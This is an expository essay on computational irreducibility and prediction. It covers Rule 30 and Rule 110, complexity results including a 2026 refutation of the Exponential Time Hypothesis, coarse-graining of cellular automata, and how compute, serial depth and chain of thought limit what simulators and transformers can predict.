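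Even a disordered pattern has some repetition, because a short block can be coloured in only a limited number of ways. In Rule 30, a block of 18 cells determines its middle six cells six steps later. A table of all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such blocks takes little time to make, and each lookup then replaces 36 cell updates. Larger tables are worth making for longer runs. With them, a computer that can look up an entry in one operation can run n steps of any one-dimensional cellular automaton in about n²/(log n)² operations instead of about n².

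So on such a computer, a known method for Rule 30 beats direct simulation by more than a constant factor. But the speedup grows slowly. It only quadruples when the number of steps goes from a million to a trillion, while the work of direct simulation grows a trillionfold.

### Memory

Ryan Williams proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that any computation taking t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes needs only about √(t log t) cells of memory. The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 25 billion cells to about six million.

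Williams's method divides the run into blocks of steps. The result of each block depends on the results of a few earlier ones, which depend on others before them, so the calculation forms a tree. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them as needed. It uses a technique from James Cook and Ian Mertz for evaluating such trees using memory that still holds other data.

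The recomputation takes vastly longer than the original run, so the method isn't a shortcut in time. It doesn't save memory for Rule 30 either. Running the rule for n rows takes about n² updates, but a computer only has to store the current row, which has about 2n cells. When t is n², √(t log t) is slightly more than n.

But the theorem does lead to a new limit on speed. Williams showed that some problems need only about n cells of memory but can't be solved in n^1.99 steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 2. If every problem solvable in about n cells could be solved that fast, his method could convert each solution into one that used noticeably fewer than n cells. But some of these problems need all n, by the memory counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem.

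Direct simulation of Rule 30 uses memory and time in the same proportions, about n cells and n² steps. Williams proved that some processes of this kind can't be made much faster, but the proof doesn't establish whether Rule 30 is one of them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

When computer scientists can't prove that a problem is hard, they often show that it is hard if some other problem is. Many such arguments have started from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it is met if at least one of them has its named value. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of values meets every condition.

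A 3-SAT problem with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments to try. Researchers had reduced the time to about 1.31ⁿ, but every known method still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under a stronger version, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as the conditions become longer.

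OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted both. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog. Ignoring a polynomial factor, the new algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no c greater than zero works.

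Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. A Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the assignments that satisfy a formula. Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Many results stating that no method does much better than trying everything lost their support. Finding k people who all know each other in a group of n takes about nᵏ steps if every set of k people is tried, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the exponent had to grow in proportion to k for any method. The strong version of the hypothesis implied that no method of finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection is much faster than comparing every pair, when the vectors are long enough. It implied a similar limit for computing edit distance, the smallest number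 of changes that turns one piece of text into another. Fortnow notes that these limits may still be correct, but they now need a different justification.

The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT takes so many variables that the savings disappear. The refutation doesn't affect the time hierarchy theorem, which needs no assumptions, or the result about Rule 110, which depends on whether P equals NC, not on 3-SAT.

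The episode shows how little failed attempts to find a shortcut can prove about irreducibility. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow acknowledged that the strong hypothesis might be false but thought anyone was unlikely to disprove it soon. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft, which it calls dated, about similar beliefs. One was that no algorithm can determine in much less than n² time whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The draft's first reason for this belief is that many people had tried to find such an algorithm, which it admits is not mathematical evidence. People believe that Rule 30 has no shortcut mostly for the same kind of reason.

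However, the new shortcut is useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time just tries every assignment until the number of variables and conditions reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the methods that existing 3-SAT programs use. So a problem can have a mathematical shortcut that doesn't make it any easier for a reasoner of realistic size.

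### Does irreducibility add anything?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed *A New Kind of Science* critically in 2002, focusing on computational complexity and fundamental physics. He addressed some of Wolfram's questions about complexity with standard techniques from theoretical computer science. This suggests a sceptical view of irreducibility as a whole. Complexity theory often already covers the precise parts of the idea, as the time hierarchy theorem does for universal systems, and the parts that go further, as with Rule 30, are conjecture.

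I think the sceptical view is right about what has been proved, but it doesn't make the question redundant.

Complexity theory has very few tools for analysing a single rule run from a single starting state, which is why the known limits for Rule 30's centre column are so weak.

Wolfram returned to the subject in January 2026 with *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*. He exhaustively searched small Turing machines instead of looking for general proofs. These searches give proven lower limits for machines of the size searched.

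One of the 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols takes exponential time to compute a simple function. The function adds one of sixteen numbers to its input, chosen in a repeating cycle. No other machine of that size computes the same function, apart from a trivial variant, so by this standard the function is irreducible. But 2,220 four-state machines also compute it, and one of them never needs more than about seven steps for large inputs.

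Another three-state machine, number 600720, also has a running time that grows exponentially, but none of the 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function is substantially faster. Wolfram expects that as machines get larger, there will be more and more functions that no further increase in size speeds up significantly. The time hierarchy theorem already guarantees that some functions stay slow on machines of every size. Wolfram's searches can turn up small, concrete candidates, but they can't confirm one, because there is always a larger machine to try.

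## Predictable features inside unpredictable systems

Parts of Rule 30's pattern can be predicted without simulating every step, even if the pattern as a whole cannot. Wolfram calls such features pockets of reducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them, and that science is possible because scientists concentrate on them.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he applies the same idea to minds. Brains cope with a world full of irreducible processes by using pockets of reducibility, and a concept such as "rock" roughly corresponds to one of them. An abstraction such as "big cats" is useful because some statements are true of both lions and tigers. On this view, science progresses by finding more pockets, and a bigger brain might be able to use more of them at once.

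### How many pockets there are

Wolfram treats the infinite number of predictable features as a fundamental fact. It is easy to prove for cellular automata that start from a single black cell on a background that stays white. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a cell 100 places from the start must be white for the first 99 steps, and a cell 101 places away for the first 100. Every distance gives a correct prediction without simulation, so there are infinitely many such predictions, but they are not useful.

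The diagonals parallel to Rule 30's right edge are more interesting pockets of reducibility, and a short argument proves that they all repeat. At each step, the colour on a diagonal flips if at least one of the two diagonals immediately to its right is black, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose those two diagonals both repeat every p steps. Then the number of flips in any p steps is always the same. If that number is even, the new diagonal also repeats every p steps, and if it is odd, the diagonal repeats every 2p steps. The right edge is always black and everything beyond it is always white, so each diagonal in turn must repeat.

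Yet even infinitely many regular diagonals don't provide a shortcut for computing the centre column. The number of predictable features is a poor measure of how much one can predict, because a single feature yields infinitely many more when sampled every second step, every third step and so on.

Wolfram's claim is therefore true of these automata but weak, since it doesn't guarantee that any of the pockets concern something a reasoner wants to know. He similarly asks whether the groupings that form inside neural networks are useful concepts or just "incidental examples of compression". One has to examine each system to find out whether it has useful pockets.

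### Coarse-graining

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched systematically for pockets of predictability. They used coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of a system's fine detail with single summary values that follow their own rule. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

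For an elementary cellular automaton, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a block length N and cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns a coarse colour to each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks. At least two different blocks must share a colour, so that some detail is lost.
3. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps to find what the middle block becomes. Nothing further away can reach it in that time.
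4. Check whether the coarse colours of the three blocks always determine the coarse colour of the result. If they do, they form the table of a new rule that covers N of the original steps in one. If two sets of blocks look the same in coarse colours but lead to different coarse results, the projection fails.

A successful projection commutes with updating: summarising the row and then running the coarse rule gives the same answer as running the original rule and then summarising. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the projection, then for every starting row a,

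P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)).

Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, not just approximately or for typical rows.

Rule 146 is a good example because its pattern looks random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above are 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counted as black only if all three cells are black.

Three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row above. If the first of the three came from 001, the second would have to come from 010 or 011, and both of those give white. If the first came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third would then come from 010 or 011, which again give white. That leaves 111 for all three. By the same reasoning, five black cells need seven above them, and seven need nine. A three-cell block is therefore all black after three steps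 exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start.

So the coarse rule turns a cell black only if it and both of its neighbours are black. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest elementary rules. Here is a case with nine black cells, where spaces separate the blocks:

```

coarse row
row 0   000 000 111 111 111 000 000    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
row 1   000 001 011 111 110 100 000
row 2   000 010 001 111 100 010 000
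row 3   000 101 010 111 010 101 000    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
```

Rule 128 also has a shortcut. After t of its steps, a cell is black only if it and the t cells on each side all started black. To determine whether a block of Rule 146 is all black at step 3,000, one only has to check whether 6,003 particular cells in the starting row are all black.

But the coarse row leaves out most of the pattern. In row 3, the blocks 000, 101 and 010 all count as white. If coin tosses set the starting row, one block in eight starts all black, but only one in 512 is all black at step 3, and one in 32,768 at step 6. Rule 146 goes on producing an intricate pattern while the coarse row turns almost entirely white. For nearly every block, the correct prediction is then only that it isn't all black, which leaves seven possibilities.

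### What a coarse description loses

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two ways a projection can lose information. Some differences between blocks die out, so ignoring them doesn't affect the later pattern. Others persist and spread, but the projection hides them. In Rule 146, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short segment of the starting row without changing the coarse row. The change spread through the original pattern without limit, while the coarse pattern stayed exactly the same.

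Only the second kind of loss can turn a complex rule into a simple one. If a projection ignores only differences that die out, the coarse rule can still produce all the long-term behaviour of the original and is just as complex. Rule 110 has many such projections. With blocks of twelve cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks this way. That shrinks the table a predictor needs but doesn't let it skip ahead.

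The coarse description of Rule 184 resembles an ordinary human concept. The rule is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The three resulting colours mostly correspond to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, with exceptions in the pairs next to a jam. Someone with only the coarse row can follow a jam but can't tell which cell of a half-full pair holds the car.

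Finding a good projection can take a lot of work. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection onto two colours for blocks of up to four cells. Blocks of four have 65,534 such projections, and blocks of five have about four billion. For larger blocks they used a different method, which starts by giving two blocks the same colour and then does the same for any other blocks that the commuting condition requires to match. The starting pair fails if every block ends up the same colour.

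### Why 240 rules is less than it sounds

Using both methods, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed with the other sixteen, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of those rules that swap left and right, black and white, or both. They suspected that they failed because they lacked the computing power, not because of a more fundamental obstacle.

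The count includes many coarse versions that are almost empty. The clearest case is Rule 110, which the 2004 paper reduces to Rule 0, the rule that turns every cell white. The projection divides the row into blocks of five cells and colors a block black if it is 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so every block is white from the first coarse step onwards.

One can check by hand that Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, where 0 is white and 1 is black. Seven cells in the previous row, labelled a to g, determine the block. A cell becomes white only if the three cells above it were 000, 100 or 111, and in each of these the last two cells match. The three white cells in the block therefore require b = c, d = e and f = g. The two black cells then require c to differ from d, and e from f. The middle white cell comes from c, d and e, which must be 100 because c differs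 from d. That makes f and g both 1, so the last cell comes from 011, which produces black instead of the required white.

Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have some block they can't produce, and any such rule has a coarse version of this kind. Each of these rules would count as a success even if it had no other pocket of reducibility.

The other thirty rules can produce every block. Rule 30 is one of them, because changing the left neighbour always changes the result. To build a row that produces any given block, one can choose the two rightmost cells freely and then work leftwards, setting each cell to give the required result. Fourteen of the thirty are additive rules like Rule 90, or additive rules with the colours inverted after each step, and these still have algebraic shortcuts. The remaining sixteen are exactly the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain.

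Israeli and Goldenfeld recognised that missing blocks give trivial results and tried to exclude those results. In an experiment with randomly generated rules, they allowed only projections that assigned equal numbers of original colours to two coarse colours. They still nearly always found a projection that worked if a very short program could generate the rule's table. The table for a large block is this simple because a short program can generate it by running the original rule. They concluded from numerical evidence that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, but they did not prove it.

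Their figures for small blocks suggest that the structure helps. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a projection onto two colours, whereas the success rate for randomly chosen four-colour rules was about one in 16 million.

### Coarse versions of universal rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld treat Rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, but no one has proved that it is irreducible. They present its reduction to Rule 0 as evidence that an irreducible system can have a predictable coarse version, though they acknowledge that this one is trivial. Some later accounts omit that qualification. The review article *Prediction* (2010) describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" from the right coarse-grained perspective. However, this coarse version lets us predict only that one block in 32 will be missing.

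Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed a universal automaton with fourteen colours that gives a less trivial result. They specified only the parts of the rule table that its computations use. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the table by leaving the cell unchanged in every unspecified case, then found a projection from pairs of cells onto four colours. The coarse version never changes, and it correctly shows where three types of lasting structure are but leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

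They also describe a universal automaton whose coarse version is Rule 128. Each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, so ignoring the letters leaves a system that is easy to predict. This shows that an irreducible system can have a non-trivial predictable pocket, but only because the construction puts two unconnected systems in the same cells.

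A coarse version of a universal automaton that has a general shortcut must leave out the results of some computations. For example, if the shortcut is fast enough, the time hierarchy theorem implies that the coarse row can't always show whether an emulated program has stopped. Israeli and Goldenfeld reply to Wolfram that physicists rarely need that much detail, so a system's irreducibility is a poor measure of how hard its physics is. Their reply is reasonable if the coarse description keeps what the physicist is asking about.

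### Particles and collisions

Moving particles are another kind of pocket. The glider in the Game of Life moves across an empty grid, but in some one-dimensional automata particles move across a repeating background. Someone who knows how fast each type moves and what happens when two collide can predict part of the pattern without updating individual cells.

Rule 54 has particles simple enough to check by hand. A cell changes colour if at least one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise stays the same. The rule's usual background alternates between rows of single black cells, spaced four places apart, and rows of black cells in groups of three.

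A particle can be a boundary between two regions that are out of step with each other in this alternation. In the rows below, dots are white cells. Row 0 has single black cells on the left and right and groups of three in the middle. The left boundary moves right and the right boundary moves left, each at one cell per step.

```
row 0   ..1...1.111.111.1...1..
row 1   .111.111...1...111.111.
row 2   1...1...1.111.1...1...1
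row 3   11.111.111...111.111.11
row 4   ..1...1...1.1...1...1..
row 5   .111.111.11111.111.111.
row 6   1...1...1.....1...1...1
row 7   11.111.111...111.111.11
row 8   ..1...1...1.1...1...1..
```

The two moving particles meet and leave a stationary one, where the distance between single black cells is alternately two and six instead of four. The stationary particle repeats every four steps, so row 8 is the same as row 4. If another right-moving particle later hits it, the two become a single left-moving particle. In the mirror image of this collision, a left-moving particle hits the stationary one and the two become a single right-moving particle.

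These results form a small catalogue. Suppose there are right-moving particles at positions −1,000 and 0, and a left-moving particle at position 1,000. The particles from 0 and 1,000 meet near position 500 after about 500 steps and leave a stationary particle. The other right-moving particle hits it at about step 1,500, producing a left-moving particle that is near position −500 by step 2,500. The rest is background, which is easy to fill in because it repeats. This prediction requires looking up two collisions in the catalogue, whereas direct simulation would require millions of cell updates.

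A complete catalogue would also record the few cells by which a collision shifts a particle's path. It would have to cover three-particle collisions and a second type of stationary particle, with distances of three and seven. If the starting row is disordered, one first has to simulate the rule until the pattern settles into particles and background.

Rule 110 also has particles on a repeating background, but it has more types of them, and the result of a collision can depend on the exact spacing between the particles. A catalogue of the particles and their collisions lets a predictor follow the particles instead of the cells, which saves a lot of work when the particles are far apart. But in Cook's emulation of a Turing machine, the sequence of collisions is the computation, and the catalogue provides no general way to skip to its end.

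### Laws about averages

Coarse-graining and particle catalogues give exact predictions, but most large-scale laws in physics concern averages over huge numbers of particles. Those who study irreducibility usually regard such laws as pockets of reducibility. In January 2023, Gorard likewise described traditional theoretical science as covering the cases where computations are reducible.

According to the notes for The Last Theory's podcast episode *Why I changed my mind about computational irreducibility with Jonathan Gorard* (2023), Gorard used to regard general relativity and quantum mechanics as examples of reducibility, but now thinks they are consequences of irreducibility. The context is the Wolfram Physics Project, which models the universe as a network that simple rules keep rewriting.

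The comparison is with fluids. The Boltzmann equation describes the average distribution of positions and velocities in a gas. Physicists derive it by assuming molecular chaos, meaning that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated. They then use the Chapman–Enskog expansion to derive the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow from the Boltzmann equation. In *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (2020), Gorard had already noted that his derivation of Einstein's equations has the same form.

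Irreducibility could explain why an assumption like molecular chaos works. If the small-scale process thoroughly scrambles its details, the leftover patterns are too complicated to affect the averages systematically. The averages then depend only on other averages, such as density and temperature, and follow a simple law. If the small-scale motion were more orderly, its patterns might keep showing up at large scales, and no simple law would hold.

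Wolfram made a similar argument about fluids much earlier. Wolfram Science attributes the smooth flow of a fluid to the effective randomness of its molecules' motions, which also explains why air and water flow in almost the same way. The effects of moving one particle spread rapidly to other particles but disappear from the averages. Wolfram now argues that general relativity, quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics follow from irreducibility and the limited computing power of observers.

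The difference matters for a reasoner with much more compute. In Gorard's argument, the scrambling happens in the system itself, so the averages would behave the same way for any observer. In Wolfram's version, the laws also depend on observers being unable to work out the details, so a sufficiently powerful observer might not need to describe the world with the same laws. Gorard's point concerns why pockets exist, and the laws can be called pockets in both versions because a law about averages still predicts something with less work than simulation.

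Irreducibility can't be the whole explanation. In *Irreversibility and randomness*, Dekkers and Landsman (2025) made molecular chaos precise using algorithmic randomness, a property of individual sequences that pass every randomness test in a certain computable class. They showed in two toy models that randomness in the small-scale details leads to a self-contained law for the averages. But they stress that this randomness is sufficient for such a law, not necessary. For example, a random sequence of coin tosses has heads half the time in the long run, but so does a sequence that alternates between heads and tails.

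One of their models, the Kac ring, is itself reducible. It is a circle of black and white balls, with marks on some of the links between neighbouring places. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a mark. If a tenth of the links are marked, and the marks are unrelated to the colours, the excess of one colour over the other shrinks by a fifth at each step, so only about 11 per cent of it remains after ten steps.

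Yet a single ball's colour is easy to predict by counting the marks on its path. After two full turns, every ball has crossed each mark twice and returned to its original colour, so on a finite ring the law for the averages eventually fails. The law becomes exact only as the ring's size approaches infinity. The randomness comes from the starting arrangement, not from anything irreducible in the rule.

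Rule 30 also has a predictable average. For any block of cells, exactly four blocks in the row above could have produced it, one for each choice of the two rightmost cells. If fair coin tosses set the starting row, all blocks of the same length therefore stay equally likely, and on average half the cells are black at every step. This average is predictable even though Rule 30 is one of the sixteen rules with no known exact coarse version. But it is just as predictable for Rule 90, which has a shortcut.

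Irreducibility doesn't guarantee predictable averages either. One could give a universal automaton an extra colour that appears when an emulated program stops and then spreads across the whole grid. The average colour would then depend on whether the program ever stops, which no general method can determine. Gorard's argument works only if the system scrambles small details without ever amplifying them in this way.

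Conservation laws help explain which averages remain predictable in chaotic systems. *Circuits as a simple platform for the emergence of hydrodynamics* (2025) studies deterministic, chaotic systems made of simple local operations. The paper works out which quantities each system conserves and uses them to derive equations for its large-scale flow. In simulations with three million sites and 24 million time steps, the averages closely matched the predictions, including shock waves.

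Even a correct law about averages may not let us predict a system's later state without calculating the steps before it. Wolfram Science's *Navier–Stokes equations* notes that explicit formulas for a fluid's motion are often available when the flow is very slow or sticky and the shapes are simple. For most other flows, engineers don't have to track molecules, but they still have to simulate the flow by dividing the fluid into small cells and calculating its motion one step at a time.

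## How much computing power it takes to do without an abstraction

Following every molecule in a fluid would cost engineers far too much. If cost is the only obstacle, a reasoner with enough compute could follow the molecules and drop pressure, viscosity and every other concept that describes them in bulk. The argument goes like this:

1. Reasoners use abstractions because running every step of a process costs more than they can afford.
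2. More compute lets them afford more steps.
3. A reasoner with enough compute therefore needs fewer abstractions.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram explains the first premise by saying that computers can often "go through all the steps" and reach an answer without any difficult concepts, whereas brains can't. He says this is in a sense why people have to use abstraction. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, an online essay about AI, likewise treats high-level models as a way to save computation where simple rules lead to complex behaviour. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, states the conclusion that a mind that could perfectly model every detail of the world could do without abstractions.

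More computing power allows more steps, but the argument depends on how many. Even with enough steps, the conclusion does not follow, because a reasoner may still do better with an abstraction it no longer needs. For example, a computer fast enough to multiply by repeated addition should still multiply directly.

### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the argument with a game played on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million time steps, the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

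One program that gets a perfect score has a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. Another, which scores just as well, has one rule for the "top half" and one for the "bottom half". A training process that penalised long programs would probably produce the shorter program. Without that penalty, it might produce the list of 36 instructions, which contains no concept of a half.

The abstraction in this game saves memory but not time. Both programs sweep the board and make the same flips, so a faster processor is no reason to prefer either. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the list would need a million instructions, while the program with halves would still need two rules. The halves also make learning easier, because a player who discovers the right colour for one pixel can apply it to the rest of that half.

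The list of 36 instructions also relies on abstraction. The post describes it as covering every possible situation, but each instruction ignores the colours of the other 35 pixels. A table with a separate entry for every combination of board arrangement and cursor position would need 36 × 2³⁶ entries, or about 2.5 trillion. The list can be so short only because each pixel contributes to the score independently of the others.

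### Correct but costly

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the AI alignment researcher who proposed the hypothesis, John Wentworth, replied in the comments. He agreed that a mind could model the world without natural abstractions. But he argued that low-level reasoning, though correct, takes a lot of compute, and that a mind using an abstraction that doesn't match the world will make mistakes. In his view, reasoning that is correct and takes little compute uses natural abstractions. The post's author accepted this and agreed that a system with unconstrained compute has less need for them.

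Wentworth's example of low-level reasoning is a full quantum simulation, which he says could take exponentially large amounts of compute. On an ordinary computer, storing the exact quantum state of n particles that each have two possible states can take 2ⁿ numbers. Each extra particle doubles that, so a thousandfold increase in compute allows only about ten more particles. A quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth, but it would still have to track every particle.

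Even where simulation is feasible, using the abstraction can take much less computation. Simulating Rule 146 directly to determine whether a three-cell block will be all black at step 3,000 takes about nine million cell updates, whereas the coarse rule only requires checking 6,003 starting cells. Testing all 254 ways to sort the eight possible blocks into two colours takes fewer than 140,000 operations, so finding the coarse rule and using it once still takes less computation than direct simulation.

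Those numbers don't depend on how much compute the reasoner has. A reasoner with a thousand times more could easily run the nine million updates, but it would still use about 1,500 times as much compute as it needed for each answer. It would have a reason to ignore the difference only if it had no better use for the compute.

Wentworth's reply doesn't cover every case. Lucas's test for Rule 90 gives correct answers with little computation, but it isn't an abstraction. For the centre cell of Rule 30, nobody knows a correct method that takes little computation. Wentworth's reply is strongest for questions that a coarse description can answer. For other questions, a reasoner has to find an exact shortcut, run the simulation or go without an answer.

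### How far extra compute reaches

How much further ahead can a reasoner see with more compute? Suppose it knows the present colours in a one-dimensional automaton and wants the colour of one cell k steps from now. That cell depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells the step before that, and so on back to the present. The simulation has to compute all of these cells except the ones in the starting row, which takes

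1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2k − 1) = k²

updates. In two dimensions the cells at each step fill a square instead of a stretch of a row, so the total is 1² + 3² + 5² + … + (2k − 1)², or about 4k³/3. In three dimensions they fill a cube, and the total is about 2k⁴. Moore and Pnin (1997), in *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones*, give the general pattern: in d dimensions, this cone of cells takes a number of updates proportional to k^(d+1).

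The prediction horizon is how far ahead a reasoner can predict a system to a stated accuracy. For exact prediction by direct simulation, it therefore grows as

compute^(1/(d+1)).

These are the horizons for a single cell:

| Updates available | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 million steps | 9,100 steps | 840 steps |
| 1,000 trillion | 32 million steps | 91,000 steps | 4,700 steps |

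A thousandfold increase in compute lets a simulation predict about 32 times further ahead in one dimension, 10 times in two and 5.6 times in three. The gain is smaller in higher dimensions because predicting further ahead requires simulating a wider region, and the size of that region grows faster with its width.

On a closed board of fixed size, the cone stops growing once it covers the whole board. After that, every step takes the same amount of computation, so a thousand times as much compute is enough for about a thousand times as many steps. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a trillion updates are enough for a million steps, and 1,000 trillion are enough for a billion. This linear rate applies to a sealed system that the reasoner can represent in full. For one small part of a much larger world, the slower rates apply until the cone reaches the edge of that world.

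On a very small closed board, simulation can reveal a shortcut. A ring of 20 two-colour cells has 1,048,576 possible states, so it must repeat one within that many steps. It then keeps repeating the same cycle, and a little arithmetic gives its state at any later time. But each extra cell doubles the number of possible states, and a ring of 300 cells has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In the Game of Life, finding out by direct simulation whether a particular cell will be alive in 400 steps takes about 85 million updates. A machine doing a billion updates a second finishes in less than a tenth of a second, so predicting the answer with the concept of a glider saves hardly any time. For 400,000 steps, the same machine would need 2.7 years, while the glider calculation is as short as before. A program that skipped the empty parts of the board would be much faster, but only on boards that stay mostly empty.

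Shortcuts become more valuable as compute grows, even though a reasoner with more compute can more easily do without them. Moore (1997), in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, shows that predicting a cell t steps ahead in a one-dimensional additive rule, such as Rule 90, takes work proportional to t for any starting row, while direct simulation takes work proportional to t². Ignoring constant factors and assuming a long enough starting row, a reasoner with a million operations can predict about a thousand steps ahead by direct simulation and about a million with Moore's method. With a trillion operations, it can predict about a million steps ahead by direct simulation and about a trillion with Moore's method.

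### More processors or faster ones

These figures measure total compute, but the steps of a simulation also have to run in order. About 2,000 processors could finish the million updates of a 1,000-step cone in 1,000 rounds, and two million processors would be no faster.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial problems. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones. The paper argues that many important problems in machine learning, including the prediction of physical systems, are like the hard puzzle and need more serial compute, meaning more steps done one after another.

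Lookup tables like the ones that speed up Rule 30 can replace some serial steps with memory, but each extra step covered by a lookup makes the table four times as large. A thousandfold increase in memory therefore adds only about five steps per lookup.

The paper's claim has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The claim rests on the unproved assumption that P and NC differ, and it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so many ordinary cases may be easier. An approximate answer may also be easier to compute in parallel than an exact one. And a rule that looks disorderly may not need many serial steps. Rule 18 isn't additive, and the defects in its pattern wander and annihilate in pairs, yet Moore and Pnin showed that a parallel computer can predict their motion t steps ahead in time proportional to (log t)².

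### Networks that write out their steps

Large language models show the difference between serial and parallel compute. Most are transformers, neural networks that pass tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed number of layers. A transformer with 96 layers performs 96 stages in order each time it runs, whether it is asked about step 10 of an automaton or step one million. Widening the layers adds parallel compute but no more stages.

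*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer in a single pass within a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that can compute a majority vote. Predicting Rule 90 is in this class, so fixed depth doesn't prevent a transformer from predicting it any number of steps ahead. Predicting Rule 110 is outside the class unless P equals NC.

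A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, a method called chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that writing T tokens sends the information through the network T times in sequence instead of once. In an example from *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a 96-layer model can read 32,768 tokens together in 96 stages, but needs 3,145,728 stages to produce the same number one at a time.

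A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much it writes. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, for a suitably built network, the number of tokens needed grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. At that rate, reaching row 1,000 of Rule 30 takes on the order of a million tokens. This wastes the network's parallel compute, because the cells in each row can be computed at the same time, which leaves a chain of only 1,000 steps.

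Experiments on small networks are consistent with this. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) trained transformers on one-dimensional automata with 20 cells. Each model saw ten rows and had to work out the hidden rule and predict a later row. A four-layer model predicted the next row with 95 per cent accuracy, the row after that with 40 per cent, and rows three or four steps ahead with less than 25 per cent. Adding layers helped a great deal, up to about six, while making them wider hardly helped. Models trained to write out the intermediate rows were almost perfect up to four steps ahead. But the networks had to discover the rule as well as run it, so the results don't measure simulation alone.

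*Learning through Internalization* (2026) found a case where width helped more than depth. The task was to track the state of a simple machine, which has only a few states, as it reads a series of inputs. Transformers trained only on the final state failed, but a procedure that taught them to absorb the intermediate steps worked even with a single layer. One of the machines, C₇, counts round a cycle of seven. The order of the inputs doesn't affect its final state, so a network can add them all at once instead of following each state in turn. Success on a task like this doesn't show that width can replace serial steps in tasks without such a regularity.

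*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything interpretable along the way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies its own version of the measure to models whose weights are public, and finds that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. To run a long simulation, one of these models therefore has to write out the steps or pass the job to another program.

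### More compute, more abstractions

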